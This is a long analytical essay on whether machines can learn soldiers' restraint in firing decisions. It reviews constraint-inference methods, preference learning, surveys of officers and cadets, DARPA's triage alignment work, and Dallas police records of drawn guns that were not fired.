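Soft constraints are one way around this problem, though the term has two related meanings. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) treats a soft constraint as a penalty that people will accept if the goal is important enough, as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a limit that holds on average. A limit of three units of energy per trip, for instance, would allow four on one trip if other trips used less.

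A penalty, unlike an absolute ban, can account for the one strike in 100 courtyard cases. If the goal alone would have made the odds of a strike 4 to 1, and the observed odds were 1 to 99, the best-fitting penalty reduces the odds by a factor of 396. With this penalty, the 100 cases are more than 10^66 times as likely as they would be if crews had no objection to striking in courtyards.

But a penalty depends on how often people did each thing, so missing entries distort it too. If the log kept the one strike and only five of the 99 hold-fire decisions, the odds of firing would appear to be 1 to 5, and the inferred penalty would reduce the odds by a factor of only 20. The missing entries weaken the inferred penalty by the same factor as they inflate an imitator's odds of firing. If the true penalty had reduced the odds by a factor of 10, the same gaps would make crews appear to prefer striking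 in courtyards.

In tests on simulated grids, Glazier and colleagues recovered soft constraints even when one move in ten sent the traveller in a random direction. With 100 demonstrations, their method rarely found a constraint that didn't exist or underestimated a real one. On four simple tasks, Gaurav and colleagues' method recovered the constraint with an average squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar's method.

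Results were worse when the demonstrators often broke the rules. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) added random actions to their experts' behaviour so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations included a violation. As violations became more common, the trained robots broke the constraint more often. Even the most robust of the four methods, based on Scobee and Sastry's approach, got much worse at 80 per cent.

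Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated highway driving. Depending on the method, the cars broke a hidden speed limit in 14 to 33 per cent of test runs and came too close to other vehicles in 19 to 41 per cent. The method with the fewest violations earned much less reward than the others. The traffic came from recordings of real roads, but the researchers deliberately used software agents for the demonstrations. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe, so with human demonstrations there would have been no correct answer to compare the results with. Soldiers' discretionary restraint presents the same problem, because nobody knows exactly which limits they observe.

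When restraint is required, as it is toward someone who has surrendered, no rate of violation is acceptable. If soldiers break the rule once in 100 cases, a learner that fits a soft constraint will assign a high but finite penalty to breaking it. But the soldiers may have regarded the rule as absolute and broken it by mistake. The frequencies alone cannot show whether they did that or weighed the rule against other aims.

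### Learning limits without any violations

Many later methods that used neural networks had to see or try forbidden behaviour in order to learn where the limits were. This is a serious drawback if the forbidden behaviour is shooting civilians. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, introduced a method that learns a constraint from safe demonstrations only. They call it CF-KKT, for "counterfactual KKT". It works like this:

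1. Use the expert's recordings to train a model that predicts how each action changes the situation.
2. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a recording, make 64 randomly altered versions of the expert's actions, and use the model to simulate what would have happened.
3. Score each version by the reward it earns during those steps plus an estimate of what it could earn afterwards. The estimate matters because a robot that sprints and then falls over might otherwise seem to have done well.
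4. Keep the versions that score higher than what the expert did, and train a neural network to mark them as forbidden.
5. Train the same network to mark the expert's own behaviour as permitted, with the boundary close to it.

The fourth step is based on a short proof. If the expert took the best course the rules allowed, any altered version that would have earned more must have broken a rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert's course would not have been the best. In practice the experts are imperfect and the model makes mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected versions against the true constraints. In three of their five robot tasks, every selected version contained a violation, and in the other two, 92 and 95 per cent did.

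The fifth step uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are standard tests of whether a choice is the best one permitted. If a small change to such a choice would earn more, a limit must rule out that change. For example, an expert who drives at a steady 30 when going faster would earn more is probably obeying a speed limit of 30.

Both parts of the method were necessary. When the network was trained only on the better-scoring alternatives, it was good at ranking behaviour from safe to unsafe, but it set the boundary so strictly that it rejected everything. When it was trained only on the KKT conditions, it was usually too permissive, and in four of the five tasks it ranked behaviour little better than chance. Trained on both, it came much closer to accepting the right share of behaviour.

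In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that CF-KKT inferred overlapped with the true ones by 71 per cent on average, compared with 43 per cent for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used data with possible violations. (Overlap is the area forbidden in both maps divided by the area forbidden in either.) In the robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35 and 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, which it broke in about 3 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 88 under ICSDICE. A two-legged robot still broke the limit in 74 of every 1,000 steps with CF-KKT. The robots' controllers also trained on data that could include violations, after the inferred constraint had been used to filter out steps that looked unsafe.

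An army with complete recordings of its drone flights could try something similar. For each moment when a crew was watching a target, a simulator would estimate whether firing would have served the mission better than what the crew did. If so, the learner would treat firing at that moment as possibly forbidden. The learner would need recordings of the flights on which nobody fired and a good way to score the mission, but it would not need any recordings of unlawful attacks.

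In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the learner knew the exact formula for the robot's reward. When they replaced the formula with a neural network's estimate, the learner committed about two to six times as many violations. Training the network to match how the true reward changes with small changes in behaviour reduced violations in every task, but this requires knowing the true reward, and no formula exists for what a drone crew is trying to achieve.

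### Inferring care from what is still standing

Another approach infers people's preferences from the results of their behaviour, without needing a recording of the behaviour itself. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, where people must often walk, it can infer that they have been taking care not to break it. Its algorithm works out which past actions could have led to the room as it is now, and favours the preferences that make this outcome likely.

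This works only if the vase was in some danger. In one of their tests, the vase stands out of the way, where even people who did not care about it would not have bumped into it. The robot can then learn almost nothing from its survival. Scobee and Sastry's method missed the ban on a useless move for the same reason.

In war, the method could learn from a building left intact among ruins. Suppose an army has fought through a town, and satellite images show 90 per cent of the buildings destroyed but the hospital still standing. If the fighting had destroyed buildings at random, the hospital would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is up to ten times as likely if the soldiers were protecting it as if the destruction was random.

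A single surviving building is weak evidence that soldiers chose to spare it. If they destroyed 90% of a town's 200 buildings at random, 20 would still be standing, and an analyst who looked only at those 20 could invent a reason for sparing almost any of them. Choosing hospitals in advance and checking several towns would give much stronger evidence. If 90% of the buildings were destroyed in each of five towns, and each town's only hospital survived, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 100,000.

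Even then, the hospitals might have survived because they had thick concrete walls or stood on the edge of town, or because the attackers wanted to use them. Comparing them with offices of similar size, construction and location would account for some of these explanations. It is also hard to tell from the images who held back, since both armies may have shelled a town and the defenders may have chosen not to fight from its hospital.

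This method is attractive because it does not rely on soldiers or their commanders to write anything down, so it partly avoids the second premise. But it works better for buildings than for people, because a hospital that soldiers spare stays where it was, whereas after a man they spare walks away, nothing in the street shows that they saw him.

### When different motives produce the same behaviour

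All of these methods have to separate limits from goals. Gaurav and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or doing both. A crew that never strikes in courtyards might have a rule against it, or might prefer to strike elsewhere. Like most researchers in this field, Gaurav and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is known.

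Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, show that the problem is worse when people may be irrational. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce exactly the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of what a person wants.

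A soldier who always holds fire when children are near may want to protect them and act effectively on that wish. He may instead want to harm them but always do the opposite of what would achieve this. Or he may want nothing and hold fire out of habit. All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so more recordings would not help us tell which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest account of a soldier's decisions does not solve the problem. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, some absurd accounts are almost as simple as the simplest one possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is probably more complicated, because it has to describe the soldier's mistakes and biases as well as his wishes.

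The absurd accounts would do no harm in a machine that only copied the soldier, but they become dangerous when a designer extracts the reward and gives it to a machine that plans better. If that reward came from an account in which the soldier wanted to harm children and spared them by mistake, the new machine could avoid his supposed mistake and harm them.

One reply is that nobody would take such an account seriously, since people work out what others want all the time and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say that people can do it because they share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they do not get from the behaviour itself. A designer can give a machine such assumptions too. Constraint inference already assumes that people pursue a known goal fairly well, which excludes the soldier who always does the opposite of what he wants. The result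 therefore does not show that constraint inference is impossible, but it does mean that some of what the machine "learns" about restraint comes from its designer, who has to state the goal and the assumption before training begins.

Even if we assume that soldiers are reasonable, their restraint can have several reasonable explanations. A crew that holds fire over a courtyard may be saving ammunition, afraid of giving away its position, or unwilling to endanger children. If each explanation predicts that the crew will hold fire in all ten cases, those cases don't help distinguish between them.

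Changes in circumstances can help separate these explanations, as they did with the crew that waited for a man to leave his house. Suppose a crew receives more missiles, and that if it had only been saving ammunition, it would now strike 80 per cent of the time. Each time the crew still holds fire, the ammunition explanation becomes five times less likely relative to the others, and after three cases it is 125 times less likely. The learner needs to know when the missiles arrived, so supply records may be as useful as video. Fear of giving away a position would also become less plausible if crews held fire even when they were far from any enemy.

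Some motives rarely lead to different actions. A soldier who spares civilians out of mercy and one who spares them for fear of a court martial will act differently mainly when they think nobody will find out, and records are least likely to include those occasions.

The soldiers' motive for holding fire matters once the machine's circumstances differ from theirs. If they were saving ammunition but the machine infers a prohibition, it may let enemy mortar teams go on shelling its own side. If they were observing a prohibition but the machine infers that they were saving ammunition, then a well-supplied machine may strike a courtyard that the soldiers would have spared however many missiles they had. A designer who worries most about civilians could treat every ambiguous case as a prohibition, but the designer would be choosing which mistakes to risk, and the soldiers' records wouldn't help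 with that choice.

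## Asking soldiers to choose between firing and holding fire

An army could describe a situation to a hundred soldiers, ask each of them what they would do, and train a machine on the answers by preference learning. The questionnaire would record answers of "hold fire" as well as "fire", whereas a soldier who holds fire on patrol may leave no record. This method is the most direct challenge to the argument's fourth premise, that no other source of data fills the gap.

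Interviewers can also ask about cases that no archive contains. The video of the crew that waited forty minutes for a man to leave his house fitted three explanations. An interviewer could ask the crew whether it would have waited if the roof had been thin, or if the man had been alone. Interviewers can also stipulate in a scenario that a shot is lawful, which makes discretionary restraint easier to find.

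### From answers to values

The usual way to turn such answers into a reward function is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a value, v, and assumes that the probability of someone choosing option A over option B is

e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

Only the difference between the two values matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds of holding fire. If 80 of 100 soldiers would hold fire against an armed man standing beside children, the odds are 4 to 1 and the fitted difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference would be 0 if the soldiers split evenly, and about −1.39 if 20 would hold fire.

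To predict choices in new cases, a designer can break the values down into features. Palan and colleagues, for example, score a robot's movement as a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, and the learner works out the weights. Suppose 20 of 100 soldiers would hold fire against an ordinary fighter who is alone, and 80 would if he is beside children. The children then add 2.77 to the value of holding fire. If only 6 would hold fire against a senior commander who is alone, the value of holding fire minus the value of firing is −2.75 in his case. Adding 2.77 brings this to about 0, so the model predicts that about half the soldiers would hold fire against a commander who is beside children.

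Nobody asked the soldiers about that case. If they think that the presence of children rules out a shot whoever the target is, the true figure might still be 80. The designer could find out with one more question, but ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations, and someone has to decide which to ask about.

The figure of 1.39 also doesn't show why the soldiers differed. Eighty who would always hold fire and twenty who would always shoot give the same figure as a hundred who would each hold fire four times in five. Asking everyone twice would help distinguish these cases. Palan and colleagues' version of the formula multiplies the values by a number, β, that represents how reliably people pick the option they value more. Only the product can be inferred from the choices, so a small difference in value that people judge carefully looks the same as a large one that they judge carelessly.

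Unanimous answers cause another problem. If all 100 soldiers would refuse both to fire into a crowd and to shell a hospital, their answers don't show which they consider worse. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, criticise the Bradley–Terry model for not capturing how much better one option is than another. In their method, a person sorts recordings of behaviour into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. The learner uses this to infer the constraints and how serious it is to break each one.

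A designer can also cause the model to learn the wrong rates by leaving out a detail. Suppose the questionnaire does not say whether it is day or night. Sixty soldiers picture daylight and all hold fire, while forty picture darkness and half of them hold fire. The total holding fire is again 80 out of 100, so the model will predict 80 percent for both day and night, when the rates should be 100 percent by day and 50 percent at night.

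The soldiers' answers also don't show how often each case arises, which matters a great deal when a soldier has to guess what an object is. A machine that could always identify what it saw would need to learn what soldiers do when children are present, but not how often children are present. Suppose instead that the object is blurred, and that it is four times as likely to look like a gun if it is one as if it isn't. If half the people in a set of test films are armed, someone whose object looks like a gun has an 80 per cent chance of being armed. On a street where one person in 100 is armed, the chance is about 4 per cent. A machine that copied the soldiers' answers to the films would shoot many people on that street who were only holding telephones.

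### Eighty-one cadets at a screen

An Australian experiment came close to such a questionnaire, although its purpose was to test software that labels objects on a screen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Fifty-four watched clear films, and 27 watched darker, blurred versions. Only four had combat experience, though 68 had played shooting games.

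Each cadet played a gunner controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, with orders to protect colleagues on the ground and to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Cadets learned from the briefing that local civilians also carried weapons. In each film of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object. The cadet could move a crosshair and click to shoot, or let the film end.

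The researchers made two series of films and varied three features in each. In one series, the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and held a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman and held a gun or a phone. In both, the screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or none. There were 24 films in total, and each cadet saw 12.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision, in either series or at either level of clarity. Many cadets still felt that the labels had influenced them, and many stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For a figure in military clothes holding a rifle, the estimated rate of correct decisions from the fitted model was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no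 label, a difference that was also not significant.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues do not state how often cadets held fire, but this can be estimated from their other figures. In the clear films, 77.6 per cent of all decisions were correct, with accuracies of 96.1 per cent for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting. If the last two figures are the shares of each kind of decision that were correct, the cadets held fire in about 32 per cent of the clear films. A similar calculation gives 28 per cent for the blurred ones. That makes about 300 hold-fire decisions in 972 viewings, each with a record of what was on the screen.

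The researchers instead take the same percentages to show how often cadets were right when they should have held fire and when they should have shot, and conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. But half the films called for holding fire and half for shooting, so overall accuracy would then have been 82.5 per cent. Their statistical model also suggests that the cadets were ready to shoot. It estimates that they would hold fire on a figure in military clothes with a camera and a wrong label only 32 per cent of the time in the clear films, and 20 per cent in the blurred ones.

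The camera had an unusual shape, and the cadets probably mistook it for a weapon. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 32 per cent would give shooting the person with the camera a value 0.75 higher than sparing them. The model would therefore count this mistake as a preference for shooting the person. Asking the cadets how sure they were would not have solved this, because most remained confident even when they were wrong.

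The experiment measured recognition more than restraint. A cadet who correctly spared someone with a camera was showing restraint that his orders required. One who saw a rifle and took pity on the man holding it, as Orwell might have, would have made an "incorrect" decision. The recording method also counted some cases that only looked like restraint, since a cadet who was daydreaming when the film ran out appeared to have held fire. After each film, the cadets said whether they felt they had made the right decision. Also asking them why they had not fired would have caught most such cases.

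### Fifty deaths or eleven thousand

The researchers could mark the cadets' answers, but a question about proportionality has no answer they could mark against, because the law forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without giving a number. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, asked for a number in a survey of 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, and 960 members of the American public.

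Each person read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed. Respondents could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible at almost any cost, or that it was permissible up to a number of deaths that they specified. The experts mostly gave a number:

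| | Median | Middle half of answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, headquarters | 50 | 30 to 200 | 11,448 |
| Officers, air base | 50 | 20 to 100 | 30,888 |
| Academics, headquarters | 125 | 50 to 500 | 2,027 |
| Academics, air base | 50 | 15 to 100 | 527 |

A few extremely large answers account for the means. A machine that used the officers' mean as its limit would accept more than 11,000 civilian deaths to destroy the headquarters, although three-quarters of the officers who gave a number set the limit at 200 or below. It would accept even more for the air base, the less valuable target. Yet when Statman and colleagues compared each officer's two answers, they found that officers tended to set a higher limit for the headquarters, so averaging the numbers across officers reversed their ranking of the two targets.

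Taking the median limits the effect of the enormous answers but doesn't resolve the disagreement among the officers. Suppose a designer converts the officers' limits into choices about whether to attack the headquarters when doing so would kill around 50 civilians. About half would attack and half would not, so the difference between the two options' Bradley–Terry scores would be close to zero. The model would represent officers with firm and opposite views as if they were all indifferent. A machine that chose at random in proportion to the fitted probabilities would then attack about half the time, which none of the officers recommended.

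Splitting the sample by combat experience or nationality did not produce agreement either. Officers with combat experience answered much like those without it. American officers tended to accept more deaths than Israeli officers and disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the Americans' answers spanned 5.43 times their median. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes Sulitzeanu-Kenan as saying the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the right number, "but they couldn't".

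The officers did show some strengths as a source of data. Statman and colleagues included the figure of 30 deaths in the question for some respondents. This shifted the answers of academics and the public, but they found no such effect among officers. In *Unreliable Protection*, a later journal article on the survey, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) report that officers and academics both had an appropriate understanding of the principle in the abstract but did not agree on how to apply it.

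Two legal scholars who replied to the 2019 report doubted that it should have asked for a number. Amichai Cohen argued that proportionality protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. On his view, a model trained on maximum death tolls would miss most of what a careful commander does. Mordechai Kremnitzer attributed part of the disagreement to people's different estimates of what the attack would achieve. If he is right, scenarios that described the expected gain more fully might reduce the spread in answers.

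### Matching the machine to one person

Another response to disagreement is to copy a particular person's decisions instead of averaging everyone's. DARPA's In the Moment programme does this for medical triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. It describes a person by a few attributes, then sets a system to decide as someone with those attributes would. The programme focuses on trust in the sense of a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system (Turek, 2024).

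In an early study, Hu, Ray and colleagues (*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, 2024) tested four language models on 62 triage scenarios. Each scenario offered choices that expressed a high or low level of an attribute, such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert, which means favouring patients who have behaved better. The researchers gave the models a written definition of the attribute and told them which level to aim for. They also sampled answers under the opposite instruction and counted those against the options they picked. The best model then picked the intended answer 83 per cent of the time for high levels and 86 per cent for low ones, compared with about half without instructions.

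A later study, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested 64 American military medical staff. The participants answered questions that measured four attributes, including how far they would favour patients from their own unit and how much weight they gave to their own safety. They then reviewed decisions by systems that matched them to different degrees. When they had to delegate to either a matched system or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. But the correlation between how closely a system matched someone and how much they trusted it was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

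British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The announcement gives no results. The American programme has moved on to cybersecurity. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, says this second phase began in April 2025 and aims for delegation with no human in the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) adds that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent in the first phase.

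Medics' willingness to delegate to a system is a reasonable measure of whether they would use it, but it does not show that the system decides well. A medic who favours patients from his own unit may trust a machine because it does the same. Similarly, a soldier who shoots too readily might prefer a machine that does too. An army would have to decide whose restraint to copy before it could measure how closely a machine matched it, and it could not use the questionnaire to make that decision.

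Triage is also an easier case than deciding whether to fire. Whichever patient a medic treats first, there is a treatment to record, whereas a soldier who holds fire may leave no record. Patients generally want the medic to succeed and have little reason to disguise what they are, while an enemy fighter may dress as a farmer. A medic can often return to a patient he passed over, but a soldier can't take back a shot. Medics disagree about priorities but share the aim of saving lives. A soldier deciding whether to fire has to weigh the life of the person in front of him against the lives of his comrades, often without knowing whether that person is a threat.

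### Restraint that came from no soldier

Systems of this kind start from a language model already trained for other purposes, which may have its own biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

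That training usually includes learning from people's preferences between answers, but it has other parts too, so the comparison can't isolate preference learning as the cause. It does show that a model can appear restrained without having learned anything from soldiers. Suppose the army never asked soldiers about some kind of case over which they would split evenly, and the underlying model favours holding fire by 4 to 1. The machine will then hold fire 80 per cent of the time, as if it had learned from the soldiers who spared the man beside children.

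A designer could check for this by testing the model before adding any soldiers' answers, as Hu and colleagues did for triage, and by asking each question both ways. A model that answers no to both "Should the crew fire?" and "Should the crew hold fire?" is biased toward answering no. That bias could save lives when the question is whether to fire, but if a programmer changed the question to whether to hold fire, the same bias would favor firing.

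### Calm answers and frightened soldiers

People who answer a questionnaire are not tired or in danger. Some of the Australian cadets complained that the films were slow and gave them no sense of urgency, and the researchers noted that real operations can last for hours. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, discussing their own survey, say that soldiers under threat are usually more willing to use force than when they consider the same question calmly.

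A soldier can also know the right answer and not act on it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recall Alexander Blackman, a British Royal Marines sergeant who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. A questionnaire about wounded prisoners would probably not have distinguished Blackman from a sergeant who would have spared the man.

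Soldiers may also give the answer they think the army wants. If 80 of 100 say they would hold fire, but 15 of those would actually shoot, the true difference in value is 0.62 rather than 1.39. Anonymous answers would reduce the pressure to look merciful, but some soldiers might instead feel pressure to look tough in front of their comrades. Without some record of what the same soldiers do in the field, an analyst can't tell whether the answers overstate or understate their restraint.

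A simulator is a little closer to real conditions than a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues report that medics' questionnaire answers predicted what they did in a virtual emergency, including whom they treated and evacuated first. This is encouraging evidence that the answers reflect something stable about a person. But the medics knew that nobody in the simulation could hurt them, and triage does not involve deciding whether to kill.

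There is still a case for preferring the calm answers. As with aggressive driving, people may not want a machine to behave as they do. If fear makes soldiers shoot people whom they would have spared on reflection, a designer has good reason to leave the fear out. But fear is sometimes a response to a real danger. Holding fire on patrol may get a friend killed, and soldiers who feel that risk may judge it more accurately than soldiers answering a questionnaire, who risk nothing by holding fire. The designer has to decide how much of the difference between the two sets of answers comes from panic and how much from knowledge.

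### Who writes the scenarios

A questionnaire seems to defeat the purpose of learning soldiers' tacit judgment, because its writer has to put the situation into words first. If the writer doesn't realize that a crowd's silence can be a warning, no scenario will mention silence, and researchers will learn nothing about it from the soldiers' answers.

In the Moment illustrates how much writing this can require. In Hu and colleagues' study, cognitive scientists wrote scenarios to bring out particular attributes. Each author labelled the answers, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The team designed the labels to be obvious to anyone who understood the definitions, which the models then received as instructions. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a later tool for steering language models this way and also supplies a prewritten instruction for each attribute. These systems follow written descriptions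 of what matters, and the medics' answers mainly determine which description to use.

However, knowing that something matters is easier than knowing how much. A designer can list children and military rank as relevant without knowing that the weight for children, estimated from soldiers' answers, will be 2.77. Someone writing a rule has to settle such trade-offs in advance, or use a word like "excessive" and leave them to the reader. Experts can also help make the list. Hu and colleagues drew their attributes partly from structured interviews with experienced triage staff. Such interviews can bring out considerations that a researcher would miss, but only those that the staff can describe.

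Film also contains details that nobody chose to include. Some of the Australian cadets said they paid attention to body language and movement, which were not among the features the researchers varied. A model trained on the films themselves, rather than on a list of features, might learn from such cues. But the films showed actors playing a threat that the researchers had planned, and some cadets found the enemy's hostility too obvious to be realistic.

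An army with an archive of drone video could avoid writing most of the script. It could pick clips at random, stop each one while the crew still had time to fire, and ask experienced soldiers what they would do next. Nobody would need to know in advance what mattered in a clip. The answers would also provide labels for unlabeled footage, although they would describe the viewers' decisions rather than the original crew's. The viewers would still lack whatever the camera missed, such as a radio warning or the memory of an ambush on the same road the week before. A designer would have to know that these things mattered before supplying them.

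## What changes when hold-fire decisions are recorded

The argument's second premise is that military records seldom include hold-fire decisions. Some police forces keep a record when an officer points a gun at someone and doesn't fire, so policing offers a way to find out whether the omission is unavoidable or only a habit of record-keeping.

### Asking officers how often they held fire

In 2010, four researchers with careers in law enforcement won a Justice Department grant to train police officers at ten sites across the United States. During the training, 295 officers, with an average of 17 years' experience, filled in a confidential survey. The FBI (2012) published the results in its *Law Enforcement Bulletin*. The officers recalled 1,189 situations in which deadly force would have been legally appropriate. *The rarity of deadly force*, an article on Police1, a website for police officers,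 reports that they fired in 87 of these and held fire in 1,102, or 93 per cent. About 70 per cent of the officers had held fire at least once in such a situation.

The figures come from officers' memories of their whole careers and their own opinions of when the law would have let them shoot. Nobody checked the answers against official reports. An officer is unlikely to forget a shooting, but he may forget a night when he nearly shot someone, or remember the danger as greater than it was. These errors would have to be very large to change the main result. If only a quarter of the 1,102 cases were real opportunities, the officers still held fire 76 per cent of the time. If they forgot as many cases as they remembered, the figure rises to 96 per cent.

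The survey did not ask officers why they held fire. Duane Wolfe, a retired Minnesota officer, describes a time he held fire in Police1's *Why I didn't shoot*. He was alone in a corridor with a shotgun when a man suspected of attempted murder began walking back towards an apartment that might have contained weapons. Wolfe released the safety catch and shouted that he would shoot. His finger was moving towards the trigger when the man stopped.

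Wolfe counts this as a decision not to use force that the law allowed. He did show restraint by giving a warning he believed he could have skipped, but the suspect then prevented the shooting by standing still. A tally of 1,102 cases groups Wolfe's warning with acts of mercy, jammed guns and suspects who surrendered just in time. The tally also could not teach a machine whom to spare, because the survey did not describe the people in each case. One of the researchers, Dr Pinizzotto, suggested to Police1 that police agencies document the occasions when officers draw a gun but hold fire.

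### Dallas counts pointed guns

The Dallas Police Department already required such reports. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?* (Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, 2017) compared 207 shootings by Dallas officers with 1,702 cases in which officers drew their guns but did not shoot. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that officers in these cases fired at 23 per cent of suspects with a firearm and 1 per cent of unarmed suspects, and that they fired in 11 per cent of cases in which an officer was injured and 3 per cent of the others.

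Officers held fire against 77 per cent of the people who had guns, which a file of shootings alone could not have shown. The figures on injury are harder to interpret, because an officer may shoot because someone has hurt him or get hurt in a gunfight that he started.

The hold-fire cases also reversed a conclusion about race. *US police are 12 times more likely to draw a gun* (Replication Index, 2020), a blog post hostile to the study, reproduces the tables that show how. Officers shot 100 Black people, of whom 22 were unarmed, and 34 white people, of whom 5 were unarmed. These shares, 22 and 15 per cent, suggest that officers were quicker to shoot unarmed Black people. But officers had drawn their guns on 239 unarmed Black people and 38 unarmed white people, so they shot 9 per cent of the unarmed Black people they drew on and 13 per cent of the unarmed white people.

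A difference that depends on five white people could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar across all suspects, armed or not, at 9 per cent for Black people and 12 per cent for white people. Worrall, Bishopp and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Bias in Police Shooting Decisions With Real Shoot/Don't Shoot Cases*, found a larger difference in a more balanced set of shootings and hold-fire cases. They accounted for other features of each case and found that Black suspects were about a third as likely to be shot as others.

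Dallas officers fired in about 3 per cent of cases from 2013 to 2016, the four years when the city recorded both shootings and decisions to hold fire. The article in The Conversation counts 56 shootings in that period. The larger data set has 207 shootings among 1,909 cases, or 11 per cent, but it contains the same 982 Black and 239 white people who were not shot, so the extra shootings apparently come from years before officers had to report pointed guns. A machine that imitated the larger data set would fire more than three times too often, unless its designer knew about the mismatch and applied the correction for a known logging rate.

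### Pointing a gun is also a decision

The Dallas reports begin when an officer draws a gun, so they leave out everyone officers chose not to draw on. In *Work on Shootings in Dallas Published*, Wheeler concedes that officers might be unbiased in deciding whether to shoot and still be more willing to draw on minorities. If officers draw on Black people who pose little threat, the reports will include many harmless Black people they didn't shoot, which alone would make officers look more restrained towards Black people.

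Replication Index argues that this is what happened. Dallas has about twice as many white residents as Black ones, so officers drew their guns on unarmed Black people about twelve times as often relative to population. But population is a crude standard, because police do not meet all residents equally often. Wheeler points out that where police patrol and who calls them could also explain the difference.

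A follow-up analysis of Dallas's use-of-force records from 2017 tested the decision to draw for racial bias. It covered only arrests and cases of active aggression, where officers had more reason to draw, and found that officers were no more or less likely to draw on Black suspects than on others. This makes bias at that step less likely, but the records leave out people whom officers watched and then left alone.

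An army that logged every raised weapon would have a similar problem. Suppose two patrols take turns on the same road. The nervous one aims at 100 drivers and shoots 2, while the calm one aims at 5 and shoots 1. The log would show that the nervous patrol held fire 98 per cent of the time and the calm one only 80 per cent. But the calm patrol shot half as many people, so a designer who picked the patrol with the better percentage would train the machine on the wrong soldiers.

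*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) works out the mathematics of this problem for police stops. Police files contain only encounters that went far enough to require a report. If race affects whom officers stop, people of different races in the files are not comparable, even if researchers have recorded everything else that matters.

Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 minority people committing assault, and another 100 of each jaywalking. They stop everyone who commits assault, but only the minority jaywalkers. They use force on 20 of the white people, all for assault, and on 33 of the minority people, 30 for assault and 3 for jaywalking. In the files, force appears in 20 per cent of stops of white people and 16.5 per cent of stops of minority people. Officers therefore appear gentler towards minorities, although they used force against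 them more often in both situations.

Knox and colleagues applied their correction to New York City's records from 2003 to 2013. If they had ignored bias in stops, they would have estimated that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated discriminatory share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people from 10 to 39 per cent. The corrected estimates depend on how many of the stops were discriminatory, which Knox and colleagues had to take from earlier research.

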